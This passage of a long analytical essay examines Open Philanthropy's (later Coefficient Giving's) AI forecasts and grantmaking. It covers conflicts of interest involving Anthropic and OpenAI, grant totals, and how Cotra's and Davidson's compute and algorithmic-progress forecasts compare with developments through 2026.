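Reputation may also have affected some grants. A commenter in the 2025 discussion said that, according to Open Philanthropy's own write-up, Open Philanthropy could have given the Machine Intelligence Research Institute between $500,000 and $1.5 million, and chose the lowest figure because of the signal it would send. In the podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure claimed that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation in 2023 or early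 2024, and that this severely limited what Open Philanthropy could fund. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided. If either account is right, forecasts alone did not determine which groups received money or how much they received.

### What the grant totals show

The available totals aren't directly comparable, because the 2017 figure covers all work on AI risk and the later ones cover only technical safety research.

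| Year | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About $40 million | All AI risk, including $30 million for OpenAI |
| 2022 | About $25 million | Technical AI safety |
| 2024 | $46 million | Technical AI safety |
| 2025 | $157 million | Technical AI safety, in more than 200 grants |

The OpenAI grant came three years before the first AI report, so the reports cannot have caused it. In 2020, when the first reports appeared, Karnofsky's main examples of AI grants were renewed funding for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, and research on making AI systems harder to fool. He attributed none of them to a forecast. Epoch's small grant for worldview investigations paid for more research of this kind and was not a response to a report's conclusions.

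A shortage of staff also held back spending. Three members of the technical safety team left in 2021, and for a time Karnofsky handled the larger grants himself. Cotra began making grants in late 2022. A year later she thought the technical programme could easily at least double its giving if it had more people to evaluate grants. During such a shortage, a forecast that AI would arrive sooner could make more grants seem worthwhile without increasing the number made.

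Coefficient Giving more than tripled its technical safety giving in 2025. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, explained that more capable AI had made safety experiments more practical, so progress now depended mainly on money and talent. He gave these reasons for the larger budget, not the forecasts published from 2020 to 2023. The team invited applications for a detailed list of research topics and approved grants faster. Berger also wrote in March 2026 that leaders had recently been paying more attention to short timelines, and that Claire Zabel was building a team to prepare for them. He was struck by how much more accurate people with short timelines had been than he was.

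Cotra is a more direct link between the research and the grants. According to 80,000 Hours, she led technical AI safety grantmaking in 2024, four years after her timelines report. State of AI (2026), a site that collects quotations from interviews, quotes her as saying that one call for proposals led to $25 million in grants. A companion call for evidence about AI's effects on the world, from randomised trials to surveys, led to another $2 million to $3 million. Her years of forecasting probably influenced her judgment about what to fund, but none of this evidence shows that a report's figures affected the size of a particular AI grant.

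In 2023 a new Open Philanthropy team, which management later closed, was working on the comparison that the reports had left unfinished. It compared AI grants with grants for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and made rough calculations of how much good different grants would do. The results depended heavily on assumptions about timelines and the chance of catastrophe, and the funder had no house view on either. The team therefore considered surveying senior staff who worked on catastrophic risks at regular intervals to learn how widely their opinions varied. The surveys would have let it test a grant against the whole range of staff views instead of one researcher's median.

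After Davidson, Cotra and Carlsmith left in 2025, Berger wrote that the organisation increasingly needed researchers who could turn outside work on AI into a grantmaking strategy. As an example, he said there was a large gap between a good theoretical paper on using AI labour for safety research and a plan for funding it.

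## Whether a funder can judge its own questions fairly

Open Philanthropy chose the questions for its AI research, hired the authors, picked most of the reviewers and used the answers to help decide where to give money. Nobody outside could overrule it. Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS, a centre that studies philanthropy, that governments must justify their decisions to voters and businesses answer to shareholders, while philanthropy has fewer such constraints. She presented this as an advantage because it lets donors take risks, but it also leaves a funder to catch its own biases. Alexander Berger said in Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that people don't necessarily want AI companies to regulate themselves. The same worry applies to a funder that assesses the beliefs behind its own grants.

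### Researching a belief it had already acted on

By the time Open Philanthropy set up its worldview investigations, it had already recommended tens of millions of dollars for work on AI risk. A finding that transformative AI was very unlikely by 2036 would have embarrassed the people who made those decisions. Researchers in that situation can end up checking unwelcome results harder than welcome ones, even if nobody tells them to.

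A sceptical check was more important because of how the funder looked for causes. In 2016, Karnofsky recommended asking about the "highest imaginable impact" of work on any cause, even if the scenario was unlikely. Such a search also finds causes whose potential impact only looks enormous. Suppose that 5 of 100 possible causes really do have enormous potential, and that a first look also makes 10% of the others look that way. About two-thirds of the causes that look promising will then be mistakes, which only later research can rule out.

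Karnofsky thought it would take at least 6 to 12 months of further investigation or new information to bring his estimate below 10%. This may have fairly reflected how much work he had already done, but it also suggests that he expected the research to support his estimate.

In the funder's defence, it makes sense to study the beliefs that move the most money, because errors in them misdirect the most funding. The reports also included figures that did not help the AI programme. Davidson put the probability of AGI by 2036 at 8%, slightly below Karnofsky's threshold, though AGI was a harder milestone than the one Karnofsky used. Davidson also thought slow growth more likely this century than explosive growth. The stronger sign of bias is that none of the seven reports examined whether grants could reduce the danger from AI, or whether some might increase it.

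### A small circle of advisers

The three technical advisers behind the 2016 estimate were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Karnofsky called them close friends. He had met them through GiveWell and effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. He acknowledged that they were not a representative sample of researchers and that relying heavily on them was risky.

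People who share friends, reading and assumptions tend to make the same mistakes, so each extra opinion adds less information. If the errors of any two people in a group of *n* have a correlation of ρ, the group's average is only as reliable as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent people. Six researchers helped to draw up the list of open problems. If their errors had a correlation of 0.6, their average judgment would be only as reliable as that of 1.5 independent people.

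Karnofsky replied to this kind of worry in the post. He wrote that few researchers would spend so long on speculative work that did nothing for their careers, and that he had access to some who would because they were his friends. He had also discussed his conclusions with many other AI researchers and seen few signs that they found them clearly unreasonable. But those conversations were confidential and often short, and people may hesitate to contradict someone who directs a large fund. He also found that his own intuitions about what would be difficult for AI were far behind his advisers', which would have made it hard for him to notice an error they all shared.

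The later reports also relied on people close to their authors. Christiano, who was Cotra's husband by 2022, had advised her on two parts of her forecast.

However, people within the circle disagreed widely. The reviewers of Carlsmith's report estimated the risk at anywhere from one in five million to more than three in four. Review by such a group can expose disagreements among people who already take the subject seriously. It is less likely to bring out the objections of people who think the whole subject is misguided, because few of them agree to read a long report on it.

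### Whether grantees echoed the funder

Researchers who need grants have a reason to sound as if they agree with funders. When a commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* asked how a funder's attitude could spoil the work of sincere researchers, Yudkowsky answered that the funder selects people who already share its outlook, and that those who depend on it learn which opinions are safe. He had no estimate of how much each effect contributed.

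Shah remembered an Open Philanthropy staff member who tried to prevent this. When Shah worked at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, which Open Philanthropy funded, he asked the staff member what they believed about a particular question. They declined to answer because they did not want grantees to fit their opinions to the funder's. Shah found this frustrating and argued that his group was far too opinionated to do that.

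Yudkowsky recalled that staff had pointed his institute to Cotra's and Carlsmith's premises, which suggests the opposite, but both memories could be accurate. Staff may have treated grantees and applicants differently, or disagreed about how open to be. In any case, anyone could read the two reports, so a staff member's silence could have only a limited effect.

Shah accepted that some researchers might have conformed anyway, and that some communities deferred to Open Philanthropy a great deal. He thought they deferred more because of its staff's reputation as good thinkers than because of its money. If so, the same people would have deferred to a research institute with no grants to give.

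Yudkowsky also suspected that professional forecasters had told the funder what it wanted to hear. A commenter pointed out that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected the largest training run to cost $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050, while Cotra had predicted $1 billion by 2025. Forecasters trying to please Open Philanthropy would have moved towards her figure. Yudkowsky answered that they might have sensed a demand for sceptical disagreement, but he also gave more weight to the possibility that they were honestly wrong. His suspicion is hard to test by comparing forecasts, because both agreement and disagreement with Open Philanthropy can be explained as attempts to please it.

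### Whether awkward results came out late

The engineer's account of how Davidson's takeoff report was finished is evidence against the suspicion that Open Philanthropy held the report back until after ChatGPT's release. Cotra had also publicly shortened her timelines in August 2022, months before ChatGPT, and a funder trying to hide such forecasts would presumably have discouraged that. Shah, commenting on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, granted that the researchers might not have controlled the publication date, but he still did not believe the suspicion.

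The order of publication could have misled people without anyone intending it. Cotra circulated her forecast as a draft in 2020, while Davidson spent a year refining his model before releasing it. Open Philanthropy therefore applied its rule of careful review before publication less strictly to Cotra's forecast, which predicted a later date. Until she updated it, outsiders who wanted the funder's most detailed timeline had only that forecast to read.

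### Personal and financial ties

Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years, to spend as it liked. In return, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and shared responsibility for overseeing its safety and governance. Amodei and Christiano worked at OpenAI at the time and also advised Open Philanthropy. According to *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025), Karnofsky had been Amodei's roommate, and he and Amodei's sister Daniela lived with Amodei while they were engaged.

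The funder's page about the grant has a section on relationships, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the page before publication. Disclosing these relationships helps readers decide how far to trust the funder's judgment, but it doesn't make that judgment independent.

Karnofsky later said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that much of the grant's purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. He agreed that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare, other things being equal. But he thought OpenAI probably cared more about the risks than the company that would otherwise have taken its place, and he did not accept that it had been bad for the world. He may be right, though he was assessing a grant he had helped arrange and a company he had helped govern.

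In 2021 the Amodeis and five other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of its early staff came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism. Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, became the company's president, and he continued to oversee Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk until 2022.

When he left in 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, he wrote that he no longer did much grantmaking and that people were confused about his role. He wanted to get away from the power dynamics of philanthropy, and he thought the funder would benefit if it were clearer who made its decisions, especially given his marriage. He kept his seat on the funder's board for the time being. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic, where, Mathews and Goldman report, he worked on its policy for managing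 the risks of powerful models. His departure reduced the conflict of interest, but it came about three years after the conflict arose.

An interest in Anthropic would favour forecasts of short timelines and moderate danger. The company benefits if investors expect powerful AI soon and if people think a careful developer should be among the leaders, but it loses if people conclude that nobody should build such systems. Cotra's late median doesn't fit that pattern. Carlsmith's 5% risk estimate fits it better, but he more than doubled it the year after Anthropic's founding.

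The funder's main donors also had a stake in Anthropic. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a *New York Times* report that Moskovitz invested early in the company and was a nonvoting observer on its board. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved their shares to a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from selling them. By the time Anthropic went public in November 2026, the shares were worth billions. The couple's spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

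Moskovitz told the newspaper that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. A slowdown would probably reduce the value of the shares, so his statement is evidence that they had not biased him in Anthropic's favor. But the nonprofit is unnamed, so outsiders cannot tell whether it will pay for AI safety work. If it does, the budget for that work would rise and fall with Anthropic's share price.

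New donors may create similar ties. Semafor called Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic executives and expected it to be one of two main channels for donations from the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. It cited an estimate that the listings would create $370 billion in charitable assets. Stan (2026) notes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, which investigated misbehaving OpenAI agents, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Researchers who examine AI companies could come to depend on money from those companies' staff. They might then be lenient with Anthropic, be harder on OpenAI, or propose rules that suit Anthropic.

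So far, many people in AI safety have criticised Anthropic freely. Nolan describes prominent figures who broke openly with the company before its listing, including a former OpenAI researcher who said many of his colleagues considered it the company most likely to get everyone killed. This shows that the field as a whole can still criticise Anthropic, but it is weaker evidence that organisations relying on Coefficient Giving for most of their income can do so.

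In October 2026, Coefficient Giving adopted a rule for its own investments in AI and biosecurity companies. It will immediately donate any resulting shares to the Against Malaria Foundation and keep no financial interest in the companies, though it may choose other recipients later. This removes most of its reason to favour a company it has invested in. A small incentive remains because Coefficient Giving also gives heavily to global health, and a windfall for the malaria charity could free some of that money for other uses. The rule doesn't cover shares that donors own themselves, or donations from people who work at AI companies.

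### What the direction of the errors shows

Cotra's median forecast of about 2050 for transformative AI, the best-known timeline from Open Philanthropy, now looks too late. In December 2025, Karnofsky gave more than a 50% chance that it would arrive by about 2031. A funder that wanted to justify its AI programme would presumably have exaggerated how soon AI was coming. The table uses invented probabilities to show how much can be learned from a forecast that was too late, starting with three explanations treated as equally likely.

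| Explanation | Chance of producing a date that is too late | Probability before seeing the error | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff wanted to justify the programme | 20% | 33% | 13% |
| Staff wanted to seem moderate | 80% | 33% | 53% |
| Staff made an honest mistake | 50% | 33% | 33% |

The late date makes deliberate exaggeration much less likely, but it could reflect either an honest mistake or a wish to seem moderate. Such a wish is plausible for an organisation that needed academics and other donors to take it seriously. One commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* suggested that some of Open Philanthropy's work may have been meant more to convince outside sceptics than to inform its own staff.

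Two kinds of evidence could help decide between the explanations. If outsiders with no such wish made the same mistake, the funder's error needs no special explanation. The superforecasters made it by a wider margin, and forecasters whom Steinhardt recruited for his own project made it too. Even the AI specialists he consulted as a check were surprised by how fast AI improved. Another commenter said that Open Philanthropy's advisers had made unusually high investment returns by betting on faster progress than markets expected. If that is true, the advisers were ahead of most people, but they also had money at stake in the subject they advised on.

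If staff privately expected AI much sooner than they said in public, that would be better evidence that they were hiding their views to seem moderate. One participant in the discussion thought that most of the people making AI grants had put the risk of a takeover higher than Carlsmith did. But Carlsmith published his own estimate, and nobody has produced evidence that a colleague asked him to lower it. Cotra's report, as another participant remembered it, mentioned in footnotes that advisers she respected had shorter timelines, which a researcher trying to hide such opinions would have left out.

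The median is also, to some extent, the wrong number to test. AI's priority depended on at least a 10% chance by 2036, and Cotra's 15% was enough to support it. A late median therefore didn't threaten the programme, and someone who wanted to defend it while sounding cautious could have been comfortable with her forecast.

### Whether there was a house view

In its list of staff writings on AI, Open Philanthropy told readers looking for its institutional view that "No such view exists". This is convincing as a description of what staff believed. Shlegeris similarly said in the 2025 discussion that the organisation was too large, and had changed too much, for anyone to talk coherently about what it had believed.

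But an organisation with no official belief still has to set a budget. Suppose it splits its AI money between early and late arrival by probability times value, as in the earlier example. Let *p* be the chance of early arrival and *v* the number of times more good that money does in that case. A funder that spends half its money on early arrival is acting as if:

p × v = 1 − p

If *v* is 5, then *p* is about 17%, and if *v* is 1, *p* is 50%. We can't tell from spending alone which combination staff had in mind, but we can rule out many. For example, a 1% chance of early arrival would justify the same split only if money did 99 times as much good in the early case.

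In 2016, Karnofsky came close to stating a house view. The title of his post referred to "our views", but he gave the forecast as his own. He concluded that it was appropriate to act as though the chance was at least 10%. An organisation can adopt a working assumption like this without asking every employee to believe it.

Yudkowsky argued that tolerating dissent proves little, because staff can debate freely while one set of beliefs determines where the money goes. He also objected to Open Philanthropy sponsoring and citing Cotra's report, though he would have minded less if it had been labeled as obviously wrong but something that somebody might build on. Another participant thought this was harsh, since the report had never claimed much confidence and a funder can sponsor work without endorsing it. Open Philanthropy's lack of a house view is a good reason not to attribute Cotra's median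 to everyone there, but it doesn't show whose estimates determined the grants.

### Possible remedies

Outside researchers would be separate from the funder's staff but would still depend on its money, and their forecasts wouldn't necessarily be better. Open Philanthropy paid for Steinhardt's project with the forecasting company Hypermind, and the forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a commenter who had searched the funder's grants assumed that it had not paid for the project, apparently because the money went straight to the company. A complete public list of payments for research would prevent such mistakes. Steinhardt found that the better forecasters adjusted quickly after their first surprise, which is a reason to commission frequent short-term forecasts instead of a single long report.

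A funder could also announce in advance which findings would change its budget. Karnofsky did something similar in 2016 when he listed results that would have lowered his estimate, such as surveys that gave much later dates, or trends showing that computers were decades away from matching the brain's processing power. But he wrote the list after seeing the evidence, and it concerned his probability, not the budget. A more useful commitment would be to halve the AI budget if a study put the chance of transformative AI within 15 years below 3%, and to double it if the study put the chance above 50%. Staff could still depart from the rule, but they would have to explain why.

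Some beliefs may be too sensitive to publish immediately, as the speakers at the confidential 2018 talk thought theirs were. One commenter wished that people in this position would publish a hash, a short code computed from a document. The code doesn't reveal the text, but anyone who sees the document later can use it to check that nobody has altered the text. A funder could use hashes to prove what its staff believed before an event such as the release of ChatGPT, if it later published the documents.

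Paying critics helps only if they don't have to please the people they criticise. Staff judged the 2023 essay contest, and all the prizes went to reassuring or sceptical work. A future contest could reserve half the money for arguments that AI is closer or more dangerous than staff believe, and let outside critics choose the winners. This would reward some bad arguments, but it would cost little. One percent of what Coefficient Giving spent on technical AI safety in 2025, about $1.6 million, would cover the 2023 prizes seven times over.

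## How the forecasts compare with what has happened

Transformative AI had not arrived by December 2026, so nobody can score the forecast dates yet. But Cotra and Davidson calculated those dates from growth in spending, cheaper computation and better algorithms, and researchers have measured all three since 2020. Cotra's forecast of the physical computation used in the largest training run was almost exactly right for 2025. She expected growth to slow sharply after that, but it has not clearly done so. She also greatly underestimated algorithmic progress.

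### Growth since 2020

The table gives yearly growth as a multiple, so 1.4 means an increase of 40% a year.

| | Cotra's forecast, 2020 to 2025 | Cotra's forecast after 2025 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 3.0 | 1.4 | About 2.6 |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3 | 1.3 | About 1.4 |
| Physical computation in the largest run | 4.0 | 1.9 | 3.6 to 5 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.2 to 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.4 | About 3, but disputed |
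| Effective compute | 4.9 to 5.6 | 2.3 to 2.6 | 10.7 to 15 |

The spending forecast assumes a rise from $4 million in 2020, roughly the middle of Cotra's range for that year, to $1 billion in 2025. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) used the rental prices of cloud computing to estimate that actual spending grew by a factor of 2.6 a year, with a 95% range of 2.1 to 3.2. According to Wiblin (2026) in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the cost of a given amount of computation fell by about 30% a year over the past decade, so each dollar bought about 1.4 times as much as the year before.

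Published comparisons give different figures for forecast and actual growth in effective compute. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts forecast growth at 3.6 times a year and actual growth at 10.7. It draws on John Crox's 2025 assessment of Davidson's takeoff model, but Crox compared a forecast of 2.5 with actual growth of 12.

The two figures for actual growth use different measures of physical computation. The 10.7 is the product of separate estimates for spending, prices, the length of training runs and algorithms. The 12 starts from the computation used to train each model, which had grown at least fourfold a year. Epoch AI now estimates that this computation has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six, which would raise the 12 to 15.

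The online version of Davidson's model uses growth of 2.5 times a year, which is close to Cotra's rate after 2025. Cotra's inputs give a higher average for 2020 to 2030, about 3.4 to 3.8 times a year.

Cotra's figures implied that the largest training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion and use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest known run, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But according to Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive run up to July 2026 cost only hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4. Cotra overestimated spending and underestimated how much compute each dollar would buy, and the two errors roughly cancelled out.

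It is harder to tell whether growth in training computation has slowed since 2025, because companies disclose little about their newest models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still put it at fivefold a year in November. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, total spending on computation was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, but this spending also covers experiments and serving customers.

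Some of the past growth in the computation used for training can't continue indefinitely. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the increase since 2018 to longer training runs, and expects growth to slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer and developers don't compensate by using more chips. Computation has also stopped getting steadily cheaper to rent. Wiblin reports that the price of renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose 50% between December 2025 and July 2026.

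### How far each error moved the date

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* estimates that AGI needs about twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute than the AI of 2020. If effective compute grows 2.5 times a year, that increase takes 30 years, which gives 2050. At 3.6 times a year it takes 22 years, and at 10.7 or 12 times it takes 11 or 12 years, which gives 2031 or 2032.

The simplified version of Cotra's model, which uses bell curves for her hypotheses, shows how much each error contributed. The corrected figure for physical computation starts from Grok 4 in 2025 and grows by a factor of 3.6 each year. The corrected figure for algorithms is a threefold improvement every year from 2020, without Cotra's caps on the total improvement.

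| Inputs corrected | Chance that training is affordable by 2030 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | About 2048 |
| Physical computation only | 16% | About 2036 |
| Algorithms only | 30% | About 2033 |
| Both | 44% | About 2031 |

The simplification makes the first median a few years earlier than Cotra's own. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that correcting only her assumptions about algorithms would have brought her forecast close to what many forecasters now believe. But correcting only her assumptions about physical computation also moves the median by more than a decade, because she expected the boom in spending to fade after 2025.

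The caps mattered as well as the rate. Correcting both inputs but keeping the caps gives a 26% chance by 2030, instead of 44%. Cotra capped the gain for the medium-horizon hypothesis at a thousandfold over the century, a limit that threefold progress each year would reach in just over six years.

### Why the algorithmic forecast was too low

Cotra's main source, the study of image classifiers, implied algorithmic progress of 1.7 times a year, and she lowered this to 1.4 or less. For the medium-horizon hypothesis, her adjustment accounts for only about a quarter of the gap between her rate and threefold progress a year, measured in orders of magnitude. The rest comes from the difference between the study's rate and threefold progress.

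*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains that measured progress can differ tenfold depending on the task. AlexNet's score was impressive in 2012 but soon became easy to match, and few large reductions in compute were left to find, while researchers working on the best language models still had many. A commenter on Cotra's 2022 update had already pointed out that the same study reported faster progress for some language models and game-playing systems.

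Researchers still disagree about the true rate. They usually estimate it by finding models from different years with the same test score and comparing how much computation each took to train. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects such estimates, which range, including their error bars, from a 1.1-fold to a 300-fold reduction in computation a year. Its author's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. This is higher than the usual threefold estimate partly because it includes training done after a model has learned to predict text, which most estimates leave out.

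The data are also biased, because the companies that train the largest models tend to have the best methods. One study estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the economist Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for this bias might cut the total about tenfold. Over 11 years, that would lower the yearly gain only from a factor of about 2.5 to about 2.0.

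*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* raises the more basic problem that the gain from a new algorithm can depend on the size of the training run. In its experiments, the transformer (the design behind modern language models) was about 6 times more efficient than an older design, the LSTM, at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Much of what looks like a steady stream of discoveries may therefore be a few old ones whose benefits grow as developers train larger models. The study estimates progress at about 2.2 times a year for the largest models, but it extrapolates across five orders of magnitude from its largest experiment to get that figure.

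If this is right, forecasters can't treat computation and algorithms as separate trends. If training runs grew more slowly, algorithmic progress would slow too, so the growth rates that move the forecast closer to 2030 might fall together.

Better training data may explain much of the rest. Developers now filter their data heavily and train new models partly on text written by stronger ones. This helps explain the very high estimate in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures the yearly fall in the computation needed to match an existing level of ability. Matching an existing model is easier than surpassing it, so the 60× figure is a poor guide to how fast the best models improve.

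Other evidence points to a middle figure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, it attributed about a factor of three a year to algorithms, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed a factor of about four.

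Cotra's rate is below nearly all of these estimates, so it is too low if almost any of them is right. The size of her error has a modest effect on the dates. If physical computation grows 3.6 times a year from 2020, a gain of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 13 years, until 2033, if algorithms improve 2.2 times a year, and about 8 years, until 2028, if they improve ten times a year.

### Re-running the takeoff model

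In an assessment, Crox put newer figures into Davidson's takeoff model, which had projected full automation in about 2040. With Epoch's growth rates, the date moved to late 2034.

Crox then lowered the estimate of how much computation full automation would require. He judged that the best systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% takes about six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Extrapolating from o1, Crox concluded that full automation would take 2 × 10³² FLOP, about 5,000 times less than Davidson's central value. That change alone moved the date to 2032, and the two changes together moved it to late 2028. His scenarios ranged from 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030.

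*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the move to 2030 to Epoch's numbers, but those numbers account for only about half of the move. The other half depends on the 2.5% estimate, which Crox admitted was hard to base on evidence. So the re-run mixes measurement and judgment, as the original did.

His central scenario has held up fairly well so far. In it, AI can do at least 20% of AI research by the end of 2026. Chan and colleagues report that in August AI was completing 26% of such work at Anthropic with only high-level supervision. The comparison is loose, because the forecast is about what AI could do, while the 26% is what it did at a single company. In his most aggressive scenario, AI does all of the research by the end of 2026, and no company had come close to that by early December.

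### How the authors changed their forecasts

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040. She gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

Her most important reason was that the world might change rapidly before AI could do most kinds of science, because AI that automated AI research would then produce AI that could do the rest. She reasoned that if people needed ten years to build an AI scientist, AI that made the field ten times faster would let them build it in one. AI that automated AI research would also not have to learn unfamiliar jobs as quickly as a person does, so training on short tasks seemed more likely to be enough. On the other hand, companies had found fewer commercial uses for language models than she had expected.

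Faster algorithmic progress was not one of her main reasons for changing her forecast, although a commenter asked whether she still stood by her old rate. The change was in the right direction, but she did not correct that rate, which later proved to be the forecast's largest error.

One discovery pushed Cotra's dates later. In 2022 DeepMind researchers showed that developers should increase training data in proportion to a model's size, while Cotra had assumed that data should grow more slowly. The finding let developers reach a given level of performance with less compute. But Cotra had fixed the size of her model by comparison with the brain, so in her forecast the same model now needed more data. A commenter thought it strange that a better way to train AI should delay the forecast, which is a good objection to basing the model's size on the brain.

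By 2026 Cotra was underestimating AI progress within a single year. METR measures an AI system by its "time horizon", which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the system completes half the time. In January Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. In February METR estimated 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5 to 66. Cotra raised her December forecast to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). She put the chance of AI research becoming fully automated during 2026 at 10%.

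Her latest median is available only second-hand. *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, a summary of another forecaster's post, reports that she expects "AI research parity" in early 2030. She defines this as the point when the leading AI company would lose more by giving up its AI agents than by firing all its human technical staff. That is an easier milestone than transformative AI, so the 2030 date is not directly comparable with her earlier median of 2050.

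In 2021 Karnofsky estimated about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060. In December 2025 he estimated a more than 50% chance by about 2031, which moved his median nearly 30 years earlier.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from an earlier estimate of about 15%.

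### How other forecasters did

The superforecasters of 2022 made larger errors than Cotra about training costs. They expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050, but by mid-2026 the actual cost had passed their 2030 figure and was around their 2050 figure. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion by 2025 was too high, though her more conservative figure of $300 million was about right. The superforecasters did slightly better on algorithms, but their halving time of 1.6 years, which implies progress of about 1.5 times a year, was also far too slow.

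Some forecasters instead expected faster progress than has occurred. Kokotajlo and his co-authors estimated in 2026 that AI had advanced at 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. That is a smaller error than Cotra's, but they published *AI 2027* in 2025, when they could already see how fast algorithms were improving.

Short-term forecasts have been more accurate, at least for test scores. Epoch AI reports that 421 people, most of whom expected AI to surpass human workers by 2040, made predictions about 2025. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right for two hard tests, one of machine learning problems and one of mathematics. But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Cotra came third overall, so her late median in 2020 was not a sign that she forecasts poorly in general.

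People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted test scores about as well as those who expected them later. Accurate predictions of scores therefore do little to show whose timeline is right. Forecasters can agree on next year's scores but disagree about how much those scores matter for real work.

### One wrong input or a wrong method

In 2026 Scott Alexander argued in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that Cotra's framework was sound and that one input, her rate of algorithmic progress, had ruined the result. AI improved mainly through larger training runs, effective compute turned out to be a useful measure, and no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected had replaced deep learning. With the right rate of algorithmic progress and her other figures unchanged, her forecast would have surprised everyone in 2020 and would now look prescient.

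A reply on the forum LessWrong argued that the method had failed. Rough estimates work when each number in a chain is only slightly wrong, because some errors cancel out. Five numbers that are each off by a factor of two typically give an answer off by less than a factor of five. But if one number has nothing to do with the question, careful estimates of the others don't help. The reply took the evolution hypothesis, which involves calculating how much nematodes compute, as a sign that Cotra's way of generating hypotheses was no longer grounded in reality.

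Alexander had answered that the extreme hypotheses cancel out and barely affect the median. The reply compared this to an economist who predicts growth of 2.5% by averaging ordinary forecasts with forecasts that assume the Second Coming or an alien landing. The extremes might cancel, but nobody would trust the economist's other numbers. The comparison is a reasonable argument against treating a sensible-looking average as support for the method that produced it, though it is unfair to Cotra in one respect, since she gave evolution only 10% of the weight and meant it as a high estimate.

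They also disagreed about whether a new paradigm had arrived. Since 2024, developers have trained "reasoning models" that work through a problem at length before answering. The reply pointed out that GPT-5 advanced without the usual hundredfold increase in training computation, and took this as the kind of change Yudkowsky had predicted. Alexander considered it too small to count. Wiblin reports that Epoch's index of AI capabilities, which combines about 40 tests, began rising two to three times faster when reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes reasoning models as being as important as the transformer on some tests. They were an important departure that Cotra had not modelled, but they are still neural networks whose abilities grow with computation.

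The main gap in Alexander's case is that the part of the framework that relies on biology, Cotra's estimate of what a transformative model requires, is untested because no such model exists. The record since 2020 concerns growth in computation and algorithms, which she could have projected without mentioning brains. A corrected median of about 2030 matches current opinion, but this doesn't confirm her estimate, because different corrections can lead to the same date. Kokotajlo also got about 2030 from the same spreadsheet by changing each input to the value he thought most accurate.

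There are signs that the requirement was also too high. Cotra expected a transformative model to use about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. In August 2026 she guessed that a leading model uses perhaps 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP to process one token, which is roughly a word. At three or four tokens a second, that is about 7,000 times less than she had assumed, yet such models already do software tasks that take people a day. Models may still need to be much larger to transform the economy, but if they don't, Cotra made two large errors in the same direction, and current forecasts that keep her requirement predict transformative AI too late.

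Shah argues that Cotra's dates were too late mainly because she left out AI's help with research. That explanation fits the record less well, since effective compute was growing much faster than she expected even before AI was doing much research. His point may matter more in the years ahead.

### What can be judged by December 2026

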